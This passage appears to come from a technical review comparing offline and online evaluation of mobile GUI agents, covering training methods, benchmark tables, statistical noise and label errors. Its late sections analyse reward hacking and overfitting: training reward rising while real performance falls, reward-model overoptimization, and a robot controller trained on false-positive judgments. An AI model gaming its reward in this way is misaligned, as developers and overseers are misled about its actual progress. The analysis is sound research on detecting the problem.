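Online reinforcement learning can reward the outcome directly. Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and every step of a failed one −0.58. In the calendar task, tapping the day now receives full credit if the right event exists at the end. A drawback is that this method also penalises correct steps in failed attempts and rewards useless steps in successful ones.

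Xu, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on about 98,000 steps without written reasoning and 24,000 with it. Online training followed, with 16 attempts per task and at most 50 steps per attempt. They changed GRPO in three ways:

- Shorter successes earn more. If the fastest successful attempt at a task took $T_{\min}$ steps, a successful attempt of $T$ steps earns $T_{\min}/T$. When the fastest took 8 steps, a 16-step success earns 0.5.
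- Training reuses successful attempts at difficult tasks, which would otherwise be too rare to have much influence.
- Tasks on which every attempt keeps failing come up less often and eventually drop out.

The next table gives the results of the online stage, along with the offline score on AndroidControl with high-level instructions.

| Agent | Online training | AndroidWorld (%) | Offline score, AndroidControl (%) |
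|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRL-7B | Before | 56.8 | 72.8 |
| MobileRL-7B | After | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| MobileRL-9B | Before | 66.2 | 77.5 |
| MobileRL-9B | After | 80.2 | 73.9 |

Each agent gained at least 14 points on AndroidWorld, or 16 to 18 tasks, while its offline score fell. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe the offline score as largely maintained, which is fair for the smaller agent. But a developer who used that score to choose between versions would have rejected the version of each agent that completed more AndroidWorld tasks.

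Some of the divergence may arise because the online training resembled the online test more than the offline one. Many of the practice tasks were variations of AndroidWorld's own tasks, while AndroidControl data was used in SFT but not in the online training.

The two SFT stages, which relied mostly on human demonstrations, also contributed more than the online stage. They raised AndroidWorld success from 27.6% to 56.8% for the smaller model and from 7.7% to 66.2% for the larger. Online training does not work automatically, either. When Xu, Liu and colleagues left out both the reuse of successful attempts and the bonus for short ones, training collapsed after about 30 steps. The smaller agent ended at 58.5%, less than two points above its starting point, compared with 71.1% for the full method in the same series of experiments.

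Gao and colleagues used offline and then online reinforcement learning. During the offline stage, the success rate for single steps kept rising, but the rate for whole tasks peaked and then declined, so they added the online stage. In that stage, programs check outcomes that leave a clear trace, such as a web address or a file, and a model judges the rest from the task and a final screenshot.

| Model size | AndroidWorld before reinforcement learning (%) | After the offline stage (%) | After the online stage (%) |
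|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 39.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| 8B | 57.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| 30B | 67.1 | 68.0 | 75.5 |

Across sizes, the online stage added 7.5 to 14.5 points and the offline stage added 0.9 to 6.5. This is good evidence that online practice can improve an agent after offline training has stopped helping. It is weaker evidence about how the methods compare in general, because the stages differ in their tasks as well as their rewards.

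Gao and colleagues also keep a KL penalty, as Yang and colleagues recommend for offline training, but they update the reference model during training. When the current model beats the reference by a set margin in online runs on separate validation tasks, they blend it into the reference. The penalty then guards against losing basic skills without permanently keeping the agent close to its starting point.

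### New instances, templates and apps

Published AndroidWorld scores have reached the human level. Rawles and colleagues measured 80.0% for people and 30.6% for their best agent. MobileRL-9B reaches 80.2%. The largest UI-Venus-1.5 agent, which Gao and colleagues made by merging their separately trained phone, web and grounding models, reaches 77.6%. But MobileRL-9B was trained on tasks built from AndroidWorld's templates, with different names, dates and starting states. Xu, Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates of the test tasks, but the agent had still trained on the same kinds of task in the same apps.

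Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, measured how much such familiarity matters. They split AndroidWorld in three ways into training and test tasks of similar average difficulty. In the first split, the test tasks are new instances, which are familiar requests with different details, such as adding a contact with another name and number. In the second, they are new templates, which are different kinds of request in familiar apps. In the third and hardest, the apps are new. They trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT with GRPO for 500 steps on each split.

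| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,149 | 234 | 21.8 |
| Templates | 836 | 54 | 15.7 |
| Apps | 905 | 48 | 8.3 |

Gu and colleagues' headline gain of 26.1 points for new instances comes from a longer run that began with easy tasks, whereas the table compares results after equal training. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the gains were 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points. On new templates and apps, test success levelled off early while success on the training tasks kept improving.

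The exact figures deserve little weight, because a gain of 8.3 points on 48 tasks is four tasks, and half of the templates in the new-app test belong to a single recipe app. Gu and colleagues also let the agent practise on eight tasks from each new app for 50 training steps. With a separate copy of the model for each app, success rose by a further 10.4 points, or five tasks. The practice tasks came from the same templates as the test, so the agent improved on new instances of templates it had practised.

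Some of what an agent learns online carries over to other benchmarks. MobileRL-9B trained online only on AndroidWorld, yet its success rate on AndroidLab rose from 45.0% to 53.6%, or about 12 more tasks. This 8.6-point gain, measured with AndroidLab's official checks, is larger than the 3.8-point gain of the 7-billion-parameter agent, which had trained on both benchmarks.

Success on one online test also only partly predicts success on another. Gao and colleagues report scores for eleven agents on both AndroidWorld and VenusBench-Mobile, a harder phone test with tasks meant to be closer to everyday use. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.72. GUI-Owl-7B is almost 19 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, but both complete 6.7% of the tasks on VenusBench-Mobile, where the best agent completes only 21.5%. Running an agent measures its success on the tasks and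 apps in the test, and a developer still has to infer how it will do on the user's own tasks and apps.

### How much chance moves a score

With $n$ tasks and a success rate $p$, the standard error of an online score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A success rate of 34% on 115 tasks has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 43%. Many of the improvements that developers report are smaller than this margin of error of about 9 points.

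Repeated measurements vary by about as much as expected from the formula. Rawles and colleagues ran the same agent with three sets of random task details and obtained 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. They also made 20 attempts at each of a selection of tasks. With one fixed set of details, the agent never succeeded in adding an expense or editing a note, but with varied details it succeeded fairly often. A single set can therefore make an agent look incapable of something it can do. Results also varied when the details stayed the same, because the model's output was not fully repeatable.

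Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of this noise. Suppose they get the same result on 96 of 116 tasks, and of the remaining 20, only the first agent succeeds on 14 and only the second succeeds on 6. The first agent then leads by eight tasks, or about seven percentage points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about one in nine comparisons.

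Running each agent more times narrows the margin of error, but slowly. If all attempts were independent, a two-point difference near 34% would exceed the 95% margin only after about 37 runs of each agent, and a five-point difference after six. More runs also cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. An agent that always completes the same 40 tasks and always fails the other 76 gets an identical score in every run, but those scores are little evidence of how well it would do on a different set of 116.

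### How the setup moves a score

Yang and colleagues report an AndroidWorld score of 7.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Xu, Liu and colleagues list 27.6%. Lu and colleagues give two figures in between. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 20-point range, so the prompt and the software around the model must account for much of it.

One such addition is a summary after every step. Rawles and colleagues' agent compares the screens before and after each action, then records what the action was meant to do, whether it worked and what to try next. The agent uses these notes as its history. With GPT-4 Turbo and a text description of the screen, it completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 19.8% for a simpler version without the summaries and written guidelines. On the much simpler tasks of MobileMiniWoB++, however, that version completed more, 67.7% compared with 59.7%.

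Yang and colleagues found that step summaries raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 30.4% (35 of 115 tasks) to 39.1% (45 of 115). If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a difference that large about once in six comparisons. Gao and colleagues list the same model at 47.6%. If a developer improved the model by five points and changed the setup at the same time, the change in setup could easily hide the gain.

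Users run the model together with its prompt and software, so for them this sensitivity to setup is not a defect of online testing. It is a problem when researchers compare models or training methods using scores from different papers, because an agent's published score partly reflects how much effort someone put into its setup.

### What steadier online scores cost

Defenders of online testing can answer these objections with repeated runs, fixed protocols and audited judges. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the mean over several sets of task details. Xu, Liu and colleagues average three runs when they compare versions of their method. Gu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over three sets, and release their environment, prompts and training code because many competing results are impossible to reproduce. Their longer run reached 49.1% with a standard deviation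 of 8.2 points, while a run without the easy-to-hard ordering reached 45.1% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Without the standard deviations, a reader might credit the ordering with a four-point improvement that the data do not establish.

A judge needs an audit against human verdicts, separately for successes and failures. The earlier formula then gives an estimate of the true success rate:

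$$s = \frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

If a judge with $a = 0.86$ and $b = 0.14$ gave an agent a success rate of 36.7%, the corrected estimate would be about 32%. The correction is only as accurate as the audit, which has to cover the agents under comparison because the judge may recognise some agents' failures more reliably than others'.

Three AndroidWorld runs take almost 23 hours on one device, so evaluating thirty checkpoints with three runs each would take about 28 days. Parallel devices shorten the wait, though not in proportion to their number. Gu and colleagues collected training attempts 6.8 times as fast with 16 emulated phones as with one. With the same speedup, evaluating the thirty checkpoints would still take about four days.

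Training in a running environment needs far more computing infrastructure. Gu and colleagues used only 16 emulators and two H100 graphics processors, but Xu, Liu and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual phones on several machines, and 100 training steps took more than 40 hours. Gao and colleagues built a service that connects thousands of devices, yet they evaluated their web agents on only part of WebVoyager, a test on live websites, because the full test takes too long and some of its time-sensitive tasks are no longer valid.

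## What causes the gap: single accepted answers, label errors or the agent's own mistakes

An online test shows how many tasks an agent fails, but not why it fails them despite a good offline score. The three views attribute this gap to different causes: valid actions that earn no credit, histories that contain none of the agent's own mistakes, and screens that nobody recorded. Wrong labels in the recordings are a fourth possible cause. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once, so the most useful evidence comes from the few that keep the agent and the tasks fixed and vary one factor.

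### Valid actions that earn no credit

The most direct test is for people to judge the actions that failed to match. AndroidControl allows a rougher estimate because it has both high-level and low-level instructions, and an agent given the low-level instruction doesn't have to choose the step itself. If a mismatch disappears when the agent gets the low-level instruction, the agent had probably chosen a different step from the demonstrator. The agent's step may have been valid or mistaken.

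The next table uses Yang and colleagues' results on AndroidControl-v2. The GPT models describe an element, and a separate model, UGround, locates it.

| Agent | High-level score (%) | Right kind of action, high-level (%) | Low-level score (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 48.7 |
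| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.8 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3 | 74.1 | 88.9 | 42.6 |

Telling the agents which step to take raises the score by 21 to 26 points for all six. If such a low-level instruction leaves only one valid action, this gain is roughly the most that the agents could have lost through valid actions that weren't credited. For GUI-Libra-8B, the gain equals 69% of all mismatches. The share of mismatches that were valid actions could be far lower, because some of the choices the instruction corrected were wrong.

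The action-type column suggests that the share is not negligible. All six models choose the same kind of action as the demonstrator in 71 to 74% of steps, even though they come from different developers and GUI-Libra-8B had trained on AndroidControl recordings. This common ceiling may come from the test. For example, an agent can often open an app either by name or by tapping its icon, and these count as different kinds of action. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B had four tries, at least one was of the recorded kind in 86.9% of steps, up from 72.9% with one try. The recorded kind was therefore often among the actions the model was likely to take. But the models may share weaknesses, and four tries are more likely than one to include a match by luck.

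Uncredited actions could also explain why some rankings change online. GPT-4o with UGround scores seven points lower offline than GUI-Libra-8B, but both complete 49 of 115 AndroidWorld tasks. GUI-Libra-8B may have learned the annotators' habits, which would help it match more of their recorded actions without completing more tasks. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the agents also differ in many other ways, including how they locate elements.

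Xu and colleagues tested 15 combinations of framework and model in SMAN-Bench. On average, the success rate was 1.5 points higher on simple tasks and 2.7 points higher on complex ones when agents could move freely through the graph than when they were held to a single path. These small differences may be the net result of two large, opposing effects. The graph helps the agent by accepting more routes and allowing detours of up to 20 or 25 steps, but the agent also loses the correct history, which can hurt it.

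The online success of Zheng and colleagues' web agent is still the strongest sign that mismatches can be harmless, but the figures do not separate valid alternatives from mistakes that the agent later corrected.

### Wrong labels in AndroidControl

Yang and colleagues estimate the error rate in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates at about 20%. To build AndroidControl-v2, they started from 500 sampled steps and used Qwen3-VL-32B to check whether each demonstrated action matched the step's low-level instruction. For example, if the instruction is to tap the search field but the recorded tap is on a menu button, the filter removes the step. It rejected 102 steps, or 20.4%. The 20% estimate probably comes from this rejection rate, in which case it also includes any correct labels that the model wrongly rejected.

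The 20% figure may be too high, at least as the share of labels that lower agents' scores. Li and colleagues' best fine-tuned model matched 86.6% of the original labels with low-level instructions. If a fifth of those labels were wrong, an agent that always acted correctly would match only about 80%. Either fewer labels are wrong, or the scoring rule gives credit for correct actions despite some of the errors, or the model learned to reproduce the errors. Some developers accept any tap within a fixed distance of the recorded one, so a recorded tap that lies just outside the button may not lower the score.

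Wrong labels don't necessarily make the offline score a worse guide to online success. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $p$ the agent's rate of matching the correct labels and $q$ its rate of matching the wrong ones. Its score is

$$m = (1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $q = 0$, an agent with $p = 70\%$ scores 56% and one with $p = 60\%$ scores 48%. Both scores are too low, but they still rank the agents correctly. If the second agent has learned to reproduce half of the wrong labels, however, its score rises to 58%, above the better agent's 56%. This could happen when an agent trains on recordings with the same systematic errors, such as one kind of action regularly logged as another. Random errors in coordinates are much harder to learn.

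#### A filter that resembles the agents under test

A model used to remove wrong labels, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, may also reject a correct label because it misreads the screen. Related models are likely to fail on the same screen, so removing that step raises their scores more than those of other models.

Suppose 440 of the 500 labels are correct, and the filter rejects 42 of these along with all 60 wrong ones. Two agents, one related to the filter and one unrelated, each match 60% of the remaining 398 labels. Of the 42 correct labels that the filter rejected, the related agent matches 20% and the unrelated agent 50%. The unrelated agent would therefore score 59.0% on all 440 correct labels and the related agent 56.2%, but both score 60% on the filtered test.

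This matters for GUI-Libra because Yang and colleagues built two of their four agents on Qwen3-VL and used models of the same family to select their training data. They had Qwen3-VL-8B answer each recorded step ten times and discarded the step if fewer than three answers matched the label. This rule removes wrong labels, but also correct human choices that Qwen3-VL-8B would seldom make. They then had Qwen3-VL-32B draw a box around the described element and dropped the step if the recorded tap fell outside it. Filtering raised the offline score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 4.5 points after supervised fine-tuning. Part of this gain may come from cleaner labels, and part from using similar models to select both the training steps and the test steps.

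The test seems to favour Qwen3-VL-32B only slightly, if at all, though. The model had accepted the demonstrated action on all 398 steps, but it matched that action on only 83.9% of them when it had to act on the same low-level instructions itself. GPT-5 with UGround scored higher with both kinds of instruction. The test could still be biased by two or three points, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores.

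Offline scores and online success still disagree after the label errors are removed. In the table above, agents with similar scores on AndroidControl-v2, the cleaned test, have quite different results on AndroidWorld. Label errors are therefore a good reason to distrust the exact level of an AndroidControl score, but a weak explanation for the gap as a whole.

### Unfamiliar screens

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues isolates the effect of an unexpected screen. They inserted an advertisement at a random step in recorded phone tasks from the AITZ dataset. The agents still received the recorded history, so their own earlier mistakes did not affect the results.

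| Agent | Step score, original (%) | Step score with an ad inserted (%) | Score on the ad screen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.9 | 43.9 | 17.4 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 48.6 | 45.1 | 21.7 |

The average offline step score falls by only about three points because each affected recording has a single ad, but the effect on whole tasks could be far larger. If an agent has to deal with the ad before it can continue and gets only one try, it will fail about four in five of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The real loss online is probably smaller, because the agent might get another try or the ad might close by itself.

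#### An interface with every route known

Researchers seldom know all the screens in a real app and all the routes between them, so *GUI Exploration Lab* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a generated, artificial interface. Each screen shows icons with random names, and tapping an icon leads to another screen. The screens form a tree with five main branches, and "home" and "back" icons lead towards the root. Each task is to get from one screen to another. There is usually only one shortest route, and a program generates the recordings, so no annotator can mislabel a step.

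Yan and colleagues used two branches for supervised fine-tuning, two for reinforcement learning and the fifth for testing. They made one exception: during fine-tuning, the model also saw every single transition in the test branch, such as which icon leads from one screen to the next. It did not see longer routes there. They compared three stages of training for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

- Supervised fine-tuning imitates recorded routes.
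- Single-turn reinforcement learning samples one action at a recorded step and rewards its agreement with the recording.
- Multi-turn reinforcement learning lets the agent move through the interface by itself and gives a reward of 1 only if it reaches the target screen.

They then tested each version offline, on recorded routes, and interactively, on 2,162 tasks in the reserved branch.

| Training | Offline, familiar branches (%) | Offline, reserved branch (%) | Interactive, one attempt (%) | Interactive, any of five attempts (%) |
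|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.9 | 55.5 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 97.6 | 63.1 | 17.2 | 22.3 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 63.3 | 17.5 | 25.2 |

On familiar branches, supervised fine-tuning scores highest offline and multi-turn training scores lowest, 32 points behind. The interactive test reverses that order. On the reserved branch, supervised fine-tuning scores lowest offline and the other two are almost level, which matches the single-attempt interactive results. An offline test can evidently rank these agents correctly if it uses screens like the ones they will face. Three agents are too few to say how reliable this is, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the two offline scores differ only in which part of the interface they cover.

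With five attempts per task, the multi-turn agent leads the single-turn agent by almost three points, although their offline scores on the reserved branch are nearly equal.

Success also depends heavily on the length of the route. The agent trained only by supervised fine-tuning completed 99.7% of one-step tasks, 51.2% of two-step tasks and 0.3% of seven-step tasks. If its only problem were an occasional wrong tap, it would complete about 98% of the seven-step tasks. It had learned where each icon leads but not how to combine those steps into a route through an unfamiliar branch. Label errors and missing credit for alternatives can't explain this failure, because the interactive test checks only whether the agent reaches its destination.

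Yan and colleagues also changed the appearance of the reserved branch while keeping its structure. Changing the icons' pictures reduced the offline scores of all three agents to between 33 and 34%. Moving the icons reduced the scores to between 36 and 43%, and the multi-turn agent still scored highest. A redesign of a real app would probably lower an agent's score less, because real buttons usually have meaningful labels. The icons in the artificial interface have random names, so an agent has to have learned what each one does.

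### The agent's own mistakes

Multi-turn training exposes the agent to its own mistakes, and the agent trained this way did better on longer tasks. On seven-step tasks, the multi-turn agent succeeded 2.9% of the time, against 0.8% for the single-turn agent. On two-step tasks, the single-turn agent did better, with 59.7% against 52.9%. Yan and colleagues describe a run in which the multi-turn agent made a mistake on the fourth tap, went back and still reached the target.

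Either practice in recovering from mistakes or the change in reward could explain this pattern. The single-turn agent received a reward for each matching action, while the multi-turn agent received one only for reaching the goal. Isolating the effect of the agent's own history would require giving both agents the same reward. The effect of Lu and colleagues' semi-online training is similarly hard to attribute, because it changed both the history and the way training assigns credit.

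The advantage is also hard to see on real phones. After further training on 24,000 steps from real interfaces, the three agents completed 15, 17 and 18 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The order is the same as in the artificial interface, but differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. The artificial interface also lacks typing, scrolling and most of the text of a real app, so it tests little besides navigation.

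*AndroidFlux* better measures how much a mistake reduces task success. When started after a recorded error, the weaker system completed 16 fewer of the 80 tasks and the stronger one 9 fewer. An ordinary offline test does not measure this difference because it never puts the agent in that position. Agents that make equally many mistakes may therefore differ in online success because some recover better than others.

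### Written reasoning and the two scores

Another way to look for the cause is to change how a single model is trained. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in their usual way, with written reasoning before each action. They then removed the reasoning, either only when running the agent or in training as well. They did this for both the model produced by action-aware supervised fine-tuning, which puts extra weight on the action, and the final agent produced by reinforcement learning.

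| Version | Written reasoning | AndroidControl-v2, high-level (%) | Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2 (%) | AndroidWorld tasks completed (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-aware fine-tuning | In training and use | 44.5 | 32.0 | 15 |
| | In training only | 42.7 | 37.1 | 10 |
| | None | 40.2 | 35.2 | 6 |
| After reinforcement learning | In training and use | 55.8 | 42.7 | 29 |
| | In training only | 52.0 | 42.5 | 21 |
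| | None | 48.7 | 43.4 | 14 |

Removing reasoning altogether from the final agent lowers its AndroidControl-v2 score by seven points and its AndroidWorld success rate by 13 points, from 25.2% to 12.2%. Yang and colleagues note that performance drops much more online than offline, and conclude that reasoning matters most in unfamiliar situations.

However, the compounding of errors over several steps could by itself turn a modest offline loss into an online loss this large. If each version's rate of valid steps is proportional to its offline score and a task takes five steps, the agent without reasoning should complete $(48.7/55.8)^5$, or 51%, as many tasks as the full agent. That is about 15 tasks, and it completed 14. For the agent that had reasoning only in training, the same calculation gives 20 tasks, and it completed 21. The close fit depends on the assumed five steps, and assuming longer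 tasks would predict a steeper fall.

The Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2 scores are harder to reconcile with the online results. After action-aware fine-tuning, the agent scored five points higher on these recorded websites without reasoning than with it, but completed five fewer AndroidWorld tasks. The final agent trained without reasoning also scored slightly higher on the websites than the full agent, but completed fewer than half as many phone tasks. One explanation is that answering without reasoning is good enough on screens that resemble the training data, while reasoning helps on those that don't. The difference between websites and phones may also contribute.

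On phone tasks, offline and online results diverge most clearly in the earlier comparison of plain and action-aware fine-tuning. With action-aware fine-tuning, AndroidWorld success more than doubled, although the offline score fell by about five of the 398 steps. If per-step errors simply compounded, online success should have fallen slightly. Label errors are an unlikely cause because both versions were scored against the same cleaned labels.

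Two other details may help explain the rise. The better online agent matched the recorded action with at least one of four answers on 64.6% of steps, up from 59.8%. Yang and colleagues also count an AndroidWorld attempt as successful only if the agent declares the task finished. If an agent reaches the right state but never stops, it fails the whole task online and gets only one step wrong offline. A modest improvement in stopping could therefore raise online success considerably without changing the offline score.

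### An experiment that would separate the causes

Unfamiliar screens are the best-supported cause, since changing only the screens changed the scores greatly and, in the artificial interface, reversed the order of agents. The agent's own mistakes clearly cause tasks to fail, but nobody has shown in these comparisons how much of the disagreement in rankings they explain. Valid actions that received no credit could affect up to about a quarter of steps, so their effect could be large, but it would be small if most of the uncredited actions were in fact wrong.

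A better experiment would test one set of checkpoints on the same tasks offline and online. The checkpoints should include versions known to diverge, such as those trained with plain and action-aware fine-tuning. People would record several routes through each AndroidWorld task and check every label by hand. Each checkpoint would get four offline scores.

| | Recorded history | Agent's own history |
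|---|---|---|
| One accepted action | Ordinary offline answers | Semi-Online Performance |
| Several accepted actions | The same answers, scored again | Free choice among recorded routes |

All four scores should stop counting at the first action that is not accepted. Otherwise the tests with the agent's own history would also be stricter, and that alone could change the result. With the recorded history, the agent's answers stay the same, so accepting more actions or restoring the uncorrected labels only requires recalculating the scores.

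If accepting several actions brings the offline scores closer to online success, valid alternatives that get no credit are an important cause of the gap. If using the agent's own history improves the match more, that supports Lu and colleagues' explanation. If both changes help only a little, the main cause must be the screens an agent reaches after a mistake, which all four tests leave out.

The same experiment could also measure that part. Whenever a checkpoint takes its first unaccepted action on a virtual phone, the researchers would save the phone's state and have people judge whether the action was valid. The agent would then continue from the saved state several times. Its recovery rate is the share of continuations after invalid actions that still complete the task. If two checkpoints have equal offline scores but recover 20% and 50% of the time, users would notice a difference that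 the offline test doesn't measure.

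## Why scores fall during training while the reward keeps rising

The gap between offline scores and online success can also widen during a single training run. The training reward can keep rising while the agent gets worse on new recordings and completes fewer tasks, so a developer may mistake the rising reward for progress. Yang and colleagues observed this when they trained without a KL penalty, the term that keeps a model's action probabilities close to those of a reference model. They describe the failure as both reward hacking and overfitting, but these are different problems that need different fixes.

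### Runs with and without the penalty

The evidence comes from the paired runs behind the checkpoint correlations of 0.89 and 0.63. Yang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with and without a penalty, using a coefficient of 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger. Training rewards were nearly the same with and without the penalty. Without it, however, scores fell both offline, on AndroidControl with high-level instructions, and online, on AndroidWorld. Both scores were steadier with the penalty.

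The runs also differ in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible actions:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\log \pi(a \mid x).$$

In the calendar app, a model that taps the plus button 60% of the time, the day 30% and something else 10% has an entropy of 0.90. If the probabilities shift to 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy drops to 0.39. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply during training. This can be harmless, since a model that always takes the same correct action has an entropy of zero, but the model may also come to favor a wrong action.

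GRPO has trouble undoing such a mistake. Suppose the model taps the wrong button 95% of the time and the demonstrated one 5%. In two thirds of groups, all eight sampled actions miss the demonstrated button, and if their rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the rewards. The KL penalty still has an effect because it depends on the action probabilities, not the rewards. If the reference model taps the demonstrated button 30% of the time, the penalty pulls the trained model's 5% back up. Lu and colleagues protect their semi-online training differently, by sampling attempts until the standard deviation of the advantages exceeds 0.3.

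### What the penalty changed

Yang and colleagues also compared four coefficients on the 3-billion-parameter model. The first row of the table shows the model before reinforcement learning. Each offline test has two columns, one for a single answer and one where a step counts as correct if any of four answers matches.

| KL coefficient | AndroidControl-v2, high-level, one answer (%) | Any of four (%) | Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2, one answer (%) | Any of four (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
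|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 64.6 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 13.0 |
| 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 21.7 |
| 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 42.7 | 50.2 | 25.2 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 43.4 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 41.4 | 51.1 | 20.0 |

The online evidence for the penalty is weak. With the best coefficient, the agent completes 29 of 115 tasks, against 25 without a penalty. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a difference that large more than half the time. A second pair of runs, which started from a model without action-aware fine-tuning, also differs by four tasks, 24 against 20.

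The offline evidence is somewhat better. The penalty raises the one-answer score on AndroidControl-v2 by 6.0 points in the first pair and 6.5 in the second, or about 25 of the 398 steps each time. Chance alone would produce either difference about once in ten to fifteen comparisons and is less likely to produce both.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty still improves the model considerably. It completes ten more AndroidWorld tasks than before training and scores five points higher on AndroidControl-v2. If the table shows results from the end of the run, scores must have peaked above those values before the declines that Yang and colleagues describe. A developer who saved the model at its peak might have lost little by leaving out the penalty. Comparing the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by the same offline test, would show whether this is true.

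The any-of-four score on AndroidControl-v2 is the exception. Without the penalty, it ends at 58.0%, more than six points below its starting value. Before reinforcement learning, three extra answers added 20 points to the score. After training without the penalty, they add only 8, because the model's answers have become more alike. With penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, they add 10, 13 and 16 points. Variety matters online because an agent whose first action fails often needs a different one. But variety isn't enough by itself, since the agent trained with the strongest penalty keeps the most variety and completes the fewest AndroidWorld tasks of the four.

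The offline measures in the sweep also disagree about which penalty coefficient is best. The one-answer score on AndroidControl-v2 is highest at the coefficient that also does best on AndroidWorld, but the one-answer score on Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2 is highest with no penalty. The any-of-four scores on both tests are highest at a coefficient of 0.05. All of these are reasonable measures, so a developer relying on them for a warning would have had to know beforehand which one to trust.

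### Reward hacking or overfitting

It is more useful to separate reward hacking from overfitting, although a broad definition of reward hacking, as any rise in reward without real improvement, would include both. An agent that hacks the reward exploits a flaw in the scoring rule, and the trick works on new screens too. Overfitting means that the agent has learned details of its training screens that don't carry over to others.

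A model can exploit flaws in Yang and colleagues' reward. The reward gives full credit for a typed phrase that only partly matches the recorded one, and for a click anywhere inside a box that another model drew. A model could also raise its reward by copying the annotators' habits and giving up other valid actions. Yang and colleagues warn in their theory that the offline score can rise this way while the agent gets worse.

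The training curves show that the offline score also falls, on recordings the model did not train on. These recordings come from AndroidControl, which supplied part of the training data, so a model that had merely become a better copy of the annotators should have scored higher on them. The training reward curves largely overlap for runs with and without a penalty. If the runs without it had found a trick for raising the reward, one would expect them to get more reward than the runs with it.

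Overfitting is therefore the better explanation, though the test and the reward use slightly different rules. The offline test maps each click to the nearest element and is stricter about text. A model that had learned to type half-right phrases could keep its reward but lose points on the test. That probably does not explain the whole decline, because clicks make up around 60% of the actions in the fine-tuning data.

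The training setup may well cause overfitting. With 256 screens per iteration, 300 iterations cover the 40,000 recorded steps almost twice. Those steps are a subset of the fine-tuning data, so the model had already imitated each one both with and without written reasoning.

Lu and colleagues report a similar decline in task success during ordinary offline reinforcement learning, while success rises during their semi-online training. They also speak of overfitting, but they mean overfitting to "local reward signals", which leads the agent to ignore the rest of the task. This fault would appear on new screens as well as old ones. As this report uses the terms, it is closer to reward hacking, because it comes from a reward that covers one step at a time.

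An offline test would have shown the decline in Yang and colleagues' runs, but not the decline during the offline training stage of UI-Venus-1.5, where single-step success kept rising.

#### The comparison with language models

Yang and colleagues liken the decline to reward hacking in language models that learn from human feedback. They cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), which used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As a language model was trained to raise an imitation's score, that score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. Both scored the same answers, so the divergence could only come from errors in the imitation. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping in these experiments and did not improve the stand-in's score at a given distance from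 the starting model.

That last result is a reason to take early stopping seriously for GUI agents too. It may not apply to them, though, because the training reward and the test scores in Yang and colleagues' runs come from different screens.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a more recent case with the same design. A vision-language model judged whether a simulated robot had completed a task, and the robot's controller was trained on those judgments. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded. The simulator also provided the true reward for the same attempts, which revealed many false positives. The word "hacking" is justified here because a change in test data cannot explain the gap between the two rewards.

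### How to tell the two apart

For GUI agents, the missing measurement is the training reward on new screens. Let $R_{\text{train}}$ be the share of actions that the reward program accepts on training screens, $R_{\text{new}}$ the share it accepts on new screens from the same mix of datasets, and $V_{\text{new}}$ the share of actions on those new screens that people judge valid. Then

$$R_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{new}} = (R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{new}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}}).$$

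Overfitting increases the first bracket, and reward hacking increases the second. Suppose that between iterations 100 and 300, $R_{\text{train}}$ rises from 70% to 76% while $V_{\text{new}}$ falls from 82% to 76%. The total difference, $R_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{new}}$, then rises by 12 points, from −12 to 0. The change in $R_{\text{new}}$ over the same period determines how much of that rise comes from each bracket.

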